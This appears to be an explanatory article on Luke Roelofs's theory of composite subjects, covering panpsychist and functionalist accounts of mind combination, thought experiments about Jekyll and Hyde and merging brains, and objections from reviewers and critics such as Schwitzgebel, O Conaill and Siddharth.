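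Real nations are not organised like brains, and Roelofs leaves open whether they are conscious. The functionalist theory only allows that they might be, and implies that if they are, their consciousness would be nothing beyond their citizens' consciousness and would not threaten it. According to Schwitzgebel, if consciousness requires a certain level of integration, loosely organised groups like companies and nations may fall short of it. If it doesn't, he says, they may be conscious in a very indeterminate way, as the conflicting experiences of many people blend without much coordination.

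Schwitzgebel thinks that nearly every theory of consciousness leads to such questions. Suppose a system is conscious if it processes information and monitors itself in some specified way. A whole person may meet this standard, but so may their visual cortex, the nervous system of their gut, or the company they work for. Schwitzgebel calls this the nesting problem, and credits a version of it to Tomer Fekete, Cees van Leeuwen and Shimon Edelman, who named it the boundary problem in 2016.

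A theorist can respond by adding a rule that no conscious thing contains another, as Putnam and Tononi both did. Roelofs's functionalist theory removes one motive for such a rule by explaining how subjects at several levels could share experiences without competing for them. But the theory doesn't predict where such nesting occurs, and Roelofs says they are "not qualified" to say which parts of the brain are actually conscious.

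### Jekyll and Hyde at the same time

Some philosophers deny that any organ or organism is strictly a subject. They think memory and character hold a person together, so if someone rebuilt a stranger's brain to have your exact memories and personality, the person with that brain would be you. Roelofs calls this kind of subject a persona, and calls the thing in which the experiences occur a substrate. In *You are both one self and many selves*, a later article for general readers, Roelofs explains that a brain has to be working before it can form any memories, so the substrate comes first and the persona emerges from what it does.

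The parts of a persona are groups of mental states, and they need not correspond to regions of the brain. The Brains Blog's *3. Composite Subjectivity and Psychological Conflict* illustrates this with a version of Robert Louis Stevenson's Jekyll and Hyde in which both are present at once. When someone asks the body its name, it begins to say "Jekyll", interrupts itself with "Hyde", and argues with itself. When it has a chance to make mischief, one arm may try to stop the other. On calmer days it introduces itself as both and explains that they have come to an arrangement.

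In one version of the story, Jekyll and Hyde have access to each other's mental states. Jekyll has to witness every detail of Hyde's cruel fantasies, and if Jekyll notices that someone in the next room is defenceless, Hyde acts on it at once. They may even share sensations. When someone pricks the body's finger, there is a single pain, which makes Hyde want revenge and makes Jekyll wonder why anyone would do it. Their mental states are highly unified in this sense, but their desires are sharply opposed.

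A philosopher who allows only one level of subjects has to choose how much unity a subject needs. A low threshold makes Jekyll and Hyde one person, and a high threshold makes them two. Either answer leaves out something important, and in some versions of the story both thresholds are equally reasonable. Roelofs accepts both answers. All the mental states together are unified enough to meet the low threshold, so they form one subject, Jekyll-Hyde. Jekyll's states on their own meet the high threshold, and so do Hyde's, so Jekyll-Hyde contains two subjects, each more unified than the whole.

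Roelofs uses fiction because real cases of dissociative identity disorder are more complicated and ambiguous. Roelofs also declines to say what should happen in practice, including whether people with several personalities should aim to become one or treat being several as a normal variation.

Ordinary inner conflict differs from this only in degree. Plato described Leontius, who was disgusted by a pile of corpses but wanted to look at them, and who finally looked while shouting at his own eyes. Roelofs thinks that opposed desires alone don't divide a person, since people usually weigh their desires, decide, and act on the decision. Division begins when some desires keep working against the decision, much as a political party might refuse to abide by a vote in parliament. The person is then less unified than usual, and the group of mental states on each side may be more unified than the whole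 person. Roelofs would count these groups as subjects too, but adds that thinking of them that way is rarely useful and may make the conflict worse.

The comparison with politics can mislead because each member of a society has both a separate brain and a separate personality, but the parts of a mind need not be separate in both ways. The same brain regions might support both Jekyll and Hyde, while two conscious hemispheres might have almost the same character. Roelofs concludes that a human being may be composite both as a substrate and as a persona, with different parts in each case. Roelofs is therefore wary of saying simply that "we have conscious parts", which suggests a crowd of little people.

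### When two minds gradually become one

Chapter 8 is about two minds that slowly merge. In the thesis, Roelofs imagines Martian scientists putting electrodes into two people's brains, so that activity in one brain can cause activity in the other by radio. Over months or years the links multiply, until the brains are as closely connected as the two hemispheres of a normal brain. If all goes well, one mind controls both bodies and has recognisably grown out of both people.

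There seem to have been two minds at the start and one at the end. Schwitzgebel calls the puzzle of what happened in between the continuity problem. If the change was sudden, one more tiny link must have turned two minds into one, although it was much like the links before it. If the change was gradual, then for a time the number of minds was indeterminate, or was something like one and a half. We have no clear idea what that would mean, or how many people would then have rights.

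In the thesis's story, the merger of two people seems to happen gradually. At first each person has odd sensations when the other thinks in certain ways, and learns to read them as we read faces. Later they attend to the same things and can't easily say whose idea something was. If one decides to picture a yellow flamingo, the other, who is better at imagining things, might supply the image so quickly that the first person feels they produced it themselves. The merger could also fail. One person could dominate the other, both could break down, or they could wall themselves off from each other and end up rather like Jekyll and Hyde.

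The panpsychist can say that the pair was a subject all along. On the functionalist theory, the pair shares each person's mental states more fully as those states come to control more of both bodies. Roelofs suggests that an ordinary pair of people has each member's psychology about half as strongly as the member does. In borderline cases, it will be unclear whether the pair counts as an intelligent subject. Schwitzgebel thinks no approach can avoid such cases entirely, but they seem harmless, because we could describe exactly how integrated the pair was at each stage.

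Phenomenal unity is harder to treat this way. A functionalist who reduces it to other kinds of unity can say that it also increased by degrees. Someone who treats it as basic and all-or-nothing has to say that the two people's experiences were either unified from the beginning or became unified at some precise moment. In the thesis, Roelofs admits that this pushes people who take unity to be fundamental towards saying that all the experiences in the universe are unified.

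On the psychological theory, two closely unified personas at first form a very loose pair. Partway through, the pair becomes unified enough to be a persona itself, so there are three. Roelofs argues in the thesis that the original two people survive the whole process as parts, because each brain keeps working much as before and there is no moment at which either person's consciousness could have stopped. This is a good argument that the two substrates remain conscious. It is weaker for the personas, because they count as separate subjects only while each is more unified than the whole, and a complete merger would remove that difference.

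## What have reviewers and critics objected, and how good are the replies?

Schwitzgebel and Leidenhag, who reviewed the whole book, both admired it, though neither concluded that its theories are true. More detailed objections come from philosophers who think a particular step in Roelofs's argument fails, or that the idea of a composite subject makes no sense.

### The reviews

Schwitzgebel calls the book "a trove of intricate, careful, intellectually honest metaphysics" but still finds panpsychism too implausible to believe. He thinks readers can disagree with Roelofs without refuting him, because nobody can prove a general theory of consciousness like a mathematical theorem, and readers have to weigh implausible claims against one another. He says it would be reasonable to be more confident that electrons are not conscious than that any clever argument for the opposite is sound. He admits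 that pointing at a particle and calling it obviously unconscious would not refute panpsychism, just as Samuel Johnson's kicking a stone did not refute Bishop Berkeley's view that only minds and their ideas exist.

Schwitzgebel is also uneasy about relying on implausibility, because he thinks every well-developed theory of consciousness is bizarre or has bizarre consequences. Descartes denied that animals are conscious. Thomas Reid, the philosopher of "common sense", held that material objects cannot cause anything, or even keep their shape, unless immaterial souls constantly intervene. Materialists typically have to attribute consciousness to strange assemblages, or deny that a thing's consciousness depends only on what is happening in it, or both. Schwitzgebel therefore recommends doubt and reserves "a sliver of credence space" for panpsychism.

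All of this counts against the theory that electrons and tables are conscious, but not against combinationism in general, since a combinationist could believe that only brains, their larger parts and the animals that contain them are conscious. Schwitzgebel's later work is close to Roelofs's view on one point that doesn't require panpsychism. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue that the number of subjects need not be a determinate whole number, and they cite Roelofs's book as defending a similar view. One of their examples uses the theory that information is conscious when a "global workspace" broadcasts it to many other systems in the brain. They imagine a creature with seven such systems in two clusters. Some information reaches all seven systems, some reaches only one cluster, and some reaches only one system in each cluster. They see no reason to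 expect a sharp line between one imperfectly unified subject and two subjects that share information.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson support Roelofs's relaxed attitude to counting minds, but not the claim that some minds contain others. They define a subject as a maximal bundle of unified experiences, so a hemisphere whose experiences were all unified with the rest of the brain's would not count as an additional subject.

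The extra subjects also raise a moral question. Coleman (2025), in *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, points out that panpsychists seem committed to the existence of various conscious subjects within each human organism. If being conscious gives something moral status, as many panpsychists think, then it matters how well these subjects fare. Roelofs can reply that a part that shares someone's pain adds no pain to the world. But this reply may not be enough, because a part that shared all of a person's pains and none of their pleasures would have a worse life than the person, even though its life contained no additional suffering.

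Leidenhag judges the book by its stated aim of showing consistent, plausible ways in which minds might combine, and thinks it succeeds "in this more modest task, at least". She says the book addresses three kinds of problem (p. 32). "Internal" problems are reasons to think mental combination impossible, and chapters 3, 5 and 7 deal with these. "Bridging" problems arise from contingent facts about the particular parts and wholes, and chapters 4, 6 and 8 sketch how empirical research could make progress on them. The "lack-of-theory" problem is that we don't know how to think about composite subjects at all, which Roelofs addresses throughout by imagining what combination might feel like. Since most of this work is conceptual analysis and thought experiments, a reader can accept Leidenhag's verdict and still doubt that any actual brain is composite in the way Roelofs describes.

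Leidenhag found chapter 5 the hardest to understand, where Roelofs argues that "phenomenal binding" superimposes the parts' fields of experience on one another, so that from the inside each experience would seem to hint at the others. Leidenhag mentions the difficulty as a warning to readers, not as an objection, and recommends the book only to postgraduates and scholars. But the difficulty may lie partly in the idea itself, because Roelofs admits having little more than a name for this relation.

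### Having an experience and containing one

Donnchadh O Conaill's abstract for *Putting our minds together* contains two objections. One is to Experience Inheritance, the principle that an aggregate has every experience that any of its parts has. O Conaill grants that an aggregate that includes him is partly located wherever he is, but only in the sense that one of its members is there. Similarly, the aggregate may "partly" have his visual experience, but only in the sense that one of its members has it. It doesn't follow that there is anything it is like to be the aggregate.

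Roelofs's most direct reply is that aggregates "in some sense just are their many parts, taken together" (p. 27). If so, there is no additional thing that could lack the experience. This doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose Anna has a headache and Ben does not. The pair may be nothing but Anna and Ben taken together, but it is not true that Anna and Ben have a headache. Even if a whole is identical with all its parts taken together, it is not identical with any one of them, so Roelofs needs a further reason to think the whole has an experience that only one part has.

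The relation between a person and their brain may provide one. If the brain sees something, it would be odd to say that the person doesn't see it and merely contains something that does. O Conaill could answer that the person sees because the brain's visual experience guides what the whole person does. That is roughly Roelofs's conditional principle, and it doesn't support the claim that the solar system sees, since nobody's visual experience guides what the solar system does. The objection therefore weakens the functionalist theory only a little, but weakens the panpsychist theory more.

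A panpsychist could say instead that having an experience, in the barest sense, just means containing it. Then it would hardly be surprising that the solar system is conscious, but this kind of consciousness would not explain ours, because when a person is in pain, there is something it is like for the person, not only for something inside them.

Phenomenal unity may be a better basis for a reply than inheritance. If two unified experiences must always share a subject, as Roelofs argued in 2016, then the unified experiences in a brain would share one even if Experience Inheritance were false of tables. Roelofs would still need to show that this subject is the group of particles, and not the new thing that James thought appears along with it.

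Readers raised related doubts about aggregates in the comments on Roelofs's posts for the Brains Blog. David Duffy quoted the French philosopher Raymond Ruyer, who allowed that the molecules in a cloud might each have a subjectivity but denied that the cloud has one. Ruyer thought the same of crowds and machines, because their parts interact only superficially and one step at a time. Roelofs doubted that this marks any fundamental difference between a machine and an organism. That is a reasonable answer to Ruyer, whose view depends on such a difference, but it doesn't answer O Conaill, whose question about inheritance applies to every aggregate.

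### Experiences felt together

O Conaill's other objection starts from the philosopher Barry Dainton's idea that a full description of any experience must mention all the experiences unified with it. Suppose a subject hears the radio while tasting coffee, and has one part that only hears and another that only tastes. The whole subject's experience of the sound has the character of occurring along with the taste. O Conaill says the hearing part's experience cannot have this character, because that part tastes nothing. A single token experience cannot have two different characters, so the part and the whole cannot share it.

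Pierfrancesco Basile and Sam Coleman had made similar arguments, and Roelofs had already replied to them in 2016 that because the sound is unified with the taste, the taste alters it for the hearing part too. This seems to answer the objection as O Conaill states it, since he gives no separate reason why a subject without the taste could not experience a sound altered by it.

Coleman's version involves one subject who experiences only blue and another who experiences only red. He argued that a composite of the two would have to experience each colour to the exclusion of everything else, which is impossible, because "experience excludes, as well as includes". Roelofs replies that Coleman confuses lacking an experience with experiencing its absence. A subject may have no experience of blue without experiencing red *as* excluding blue. The composite need not share that lack, just as part of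 a house can be free of asbestos when the house as a whole is not.

It is still hard to say what the hearing part's experience would be like. Roelofs models it on our awareness of the hidden side of an object, and the 2016 paper extends this model from objects to experiences. We often seem to see anger in a person's face, and we are aware of the anger as present though not directly given to us. Someone may know a parent or teacher so well that they can't look at anything without sensing how that person would see it. If the subjects were really unified, this sense would have to come from the other subject's present experience, not from memory.

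The model must also fit the whole, which has both experiences, so it may seem that neither could be hidden from it. Roelofs replies that someone can simultaneously see the front of an object, be aware of its back as hidden, and see the back in a mirror. In the same way, each of the whole's experiences would present the other only as not given *through this experience*.

This account helps show what two connected hemispheres might be like, but it is harder to apply to electrons, which on Roelofs's view perceive nothing. Roelofs allows that awareness of something hidden can carry very little information, as when a slight movement glimpsed at night gives the impression of a vast creature. Also, if experiences always alter those they are unified with, a particle's experience should change when the particle becomes part of a brain. But in a comment on the Brains Blog, Roelofs accepted that the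 basic elements of our experience are "just the same as for tables" and differ only in arrangement. The 2016 paper adopts this thorough interdependence for the sake of argument, so a panpsychist could avoid the conflict by denying that it holds among particles.

Shani and Williams (*The incoherence challenge for subject combination*, 2022; in a 2025 issue of *Inquiry*) object more generally to constitutive panpsychism, arguing that tiny experiences cannot combine into an integral larger one. Some critics make only the weaker claim that the facts about particles' experiences do not guarantee the facts about ours, and a panpsychist can reply that a more complete account would provide the guarantee. If Shani and Williams are right, a better theory of phenomenal unity would not help, and they conclude that constitutive panpsychism is "a blind alley".

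According to Schwitzgebel and Nelson, Shani and Williams draw on Coleman and treat a subject as a unified perspective containing a unique set of phenomenal properties. This definition alone does not rule out combination, because a whole could share an experience with a part without sharing the part's entire set. The charge of incoherence also needs the claim that a perspective excludes everything beyond it. Gregory Miller, another defender of constitutive panpsychism, looked for a feature of awareness that would make it exclusive in this way and found none. But the charge could still succeed if a perspective is more than the experiences in it, because Roelofs would then have to explain how perspectives combine as well as how experiences are shared.

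### Does unity already require a single subject?

In the comments under *Putting our minds together*, Antoine Taillard asked whether Roelofs could answer the objections by identifying the composite experience with its components taken together. O Conaill replied with his worry that nothing explains itself, but he mentioned a way out, on which explanations connect descriptions of things. This suits Roelofs, whose explanatory condition is about what someone could work out from knowing the parts. For example, someone who knew everything about each cat in a room, including its location, could work out how much space the cats take up together, even if the group is nothing but the cats.

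O Conaill's other point is harder to answer. Even if the whole is identical with its parts, one can ask whether it is most fundamentally one thing or many, and the identity does not explain how the many are unified. He also holds that having the same subject is part of what it is for two experiences to be unified, though he admits that many would question this. If he is right, Roelofs risks arguing in a circle. Roelofs uses the unity of the parts' experiences to explain how the whole has them together, but the whole's having them would already be part of that unity.

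Experience Inheritance would remove the circularity. On Roelofs's theory, a pair of particles has both particles' experiences even before they are unified, so a common subject already exists and unity adds only the togetherness. But this reply relies heavily on Experience Inheritance, which O Conaill's objection about containing an experience calls into question.

### Can subjects combine at all?

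Siddharth thinks that Roelofs has answered the wrong question. Following the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, Siddharth distinguishes between asking *how* things must be related to compose something and asking *what it is* for them to compose something. The principle of inheritance and the hypothesis about unity tell us how composite subjects would get their experiences if there were any. In Siddharth's view they don't show that such subjects are possible, which would require a non-circular account of what a composite subject is. Siddharth's argument that they are impossible runs roughly as follows:

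1. Human subjects seem to be real unities whose experiences no other subject can share.
2. The way human subjects seem should outweigh other ideas about subjects, unless we have a positive conception of a subject that is different.
3. We have no such conception.
4. So all subjects are unified and private in this way, and none is composed of others.

Siddharth complains that Roelofs merely sets the privacy intuition aside. This complaint would be stronger if the evidence clearly supported more than the restricted version of the intuition. People know from their own case that they don't feel a stranger's pain, but they can't tell by introspection whether their brain, or their whole body except one fingernail, also feels their pain. Roelofs can therefore accept that human experience seems private but deny that it seems private in the sense Siddharth needs.

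Another intuition is more of a problem for panpsychists. David Barnett observed that a pair of people seems obviously unable to have experiences itself, and argued that the best explanation is that subjects have no parts. A functionalist can explain the intuition by saying that the two people are too loosely connected. But Roelofs's panpsychist has to say that the pair does have experiences, though not interesting ones.

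The dispute over privacy is also about the burden of proof. Goff and Roelofs's *In defence of phenomenal sharing* defends the claim that overlapping subjects can share a single experience. Siddharth quotes them as saying they "cannot positively establish the possibility or actuality of mental sharing". They answer five arguments against sharing, so that those arguments need not deter philosophers who have other reasons to believe in it. They also describe a "hybrid" panpsychism, on which a law of nature makes a new subject emerge from particles and share all their experiences. Siddharth asks what would make such a subject composed of the particles rather than a separate thing that appears alongside them. A law of nature cannot bring about something incoherent, so merely stating the law doesn't answer this question.

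Siddharth is right that defending sharing between overlapping subjects doesn't establish that subjects can overlap. The defence still matters, because if sharing were impossible, that would be a strong reason to deny that subjects can overlap. Roelofs thinks the burden of proof falls on whoever calls something impossible, while Siddharth places it on whoever departs from how subjects seem. Siddharth concedes that the case against combination rests on unsubstantiated intuitions and is "also open to accusations of begging the question". But Roelofs says in the first post on the Brains Blog that the book aims to persuade readers that minds can combine, and to do that they need more than the absence of a proof that minds can't.

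The demand for a non-circular definition seems too strict. As Siddharth notes, van Inwagen himself thought that nobody can define composition in general without using words such as "part" or "whole". Van Inwagen still believed that living organisms are composed of smaller things. If someone can reasonably believe in composite organisms without such a definition, the lack of one can't show that composite subjects are impossible. Siddharth replies that physical composition is doubtful too, since we could describe a chair as many simple things "arranged chairwise". That weakens Roelofs's comparisons with cars and livers, but it would make composite minds no more doubtful than other wholes.

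Siddharth also argues that Roelofs's view of composition may imply that there are no wholes. If a whole is nothing in addition to its parts, perhaps it is only a way for humans to group them, and then there are no composite subjects to inherit anything. Lewis drew the opposite conclusion from the same view, reasoning that if the whole just is the parts, it exists because they do. Lewis's inference seems natural, but Siddharth cites Claudio Calosi's argument that the view does imply that there are no wholes.

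The difference matters more for minds than for chairs. We could say there are only particles arranged chairwise and go on using chairs as before. But if there are only particles arranged as a person, each with its own faint experience, nobody both hears the traffic and sees the screen. Roelofs therefore can't rely only on the claim that a whole is just its parts. Phenomenal unity has to be a real relation that affects what someone feels, whether or not anyone groups the parts together.
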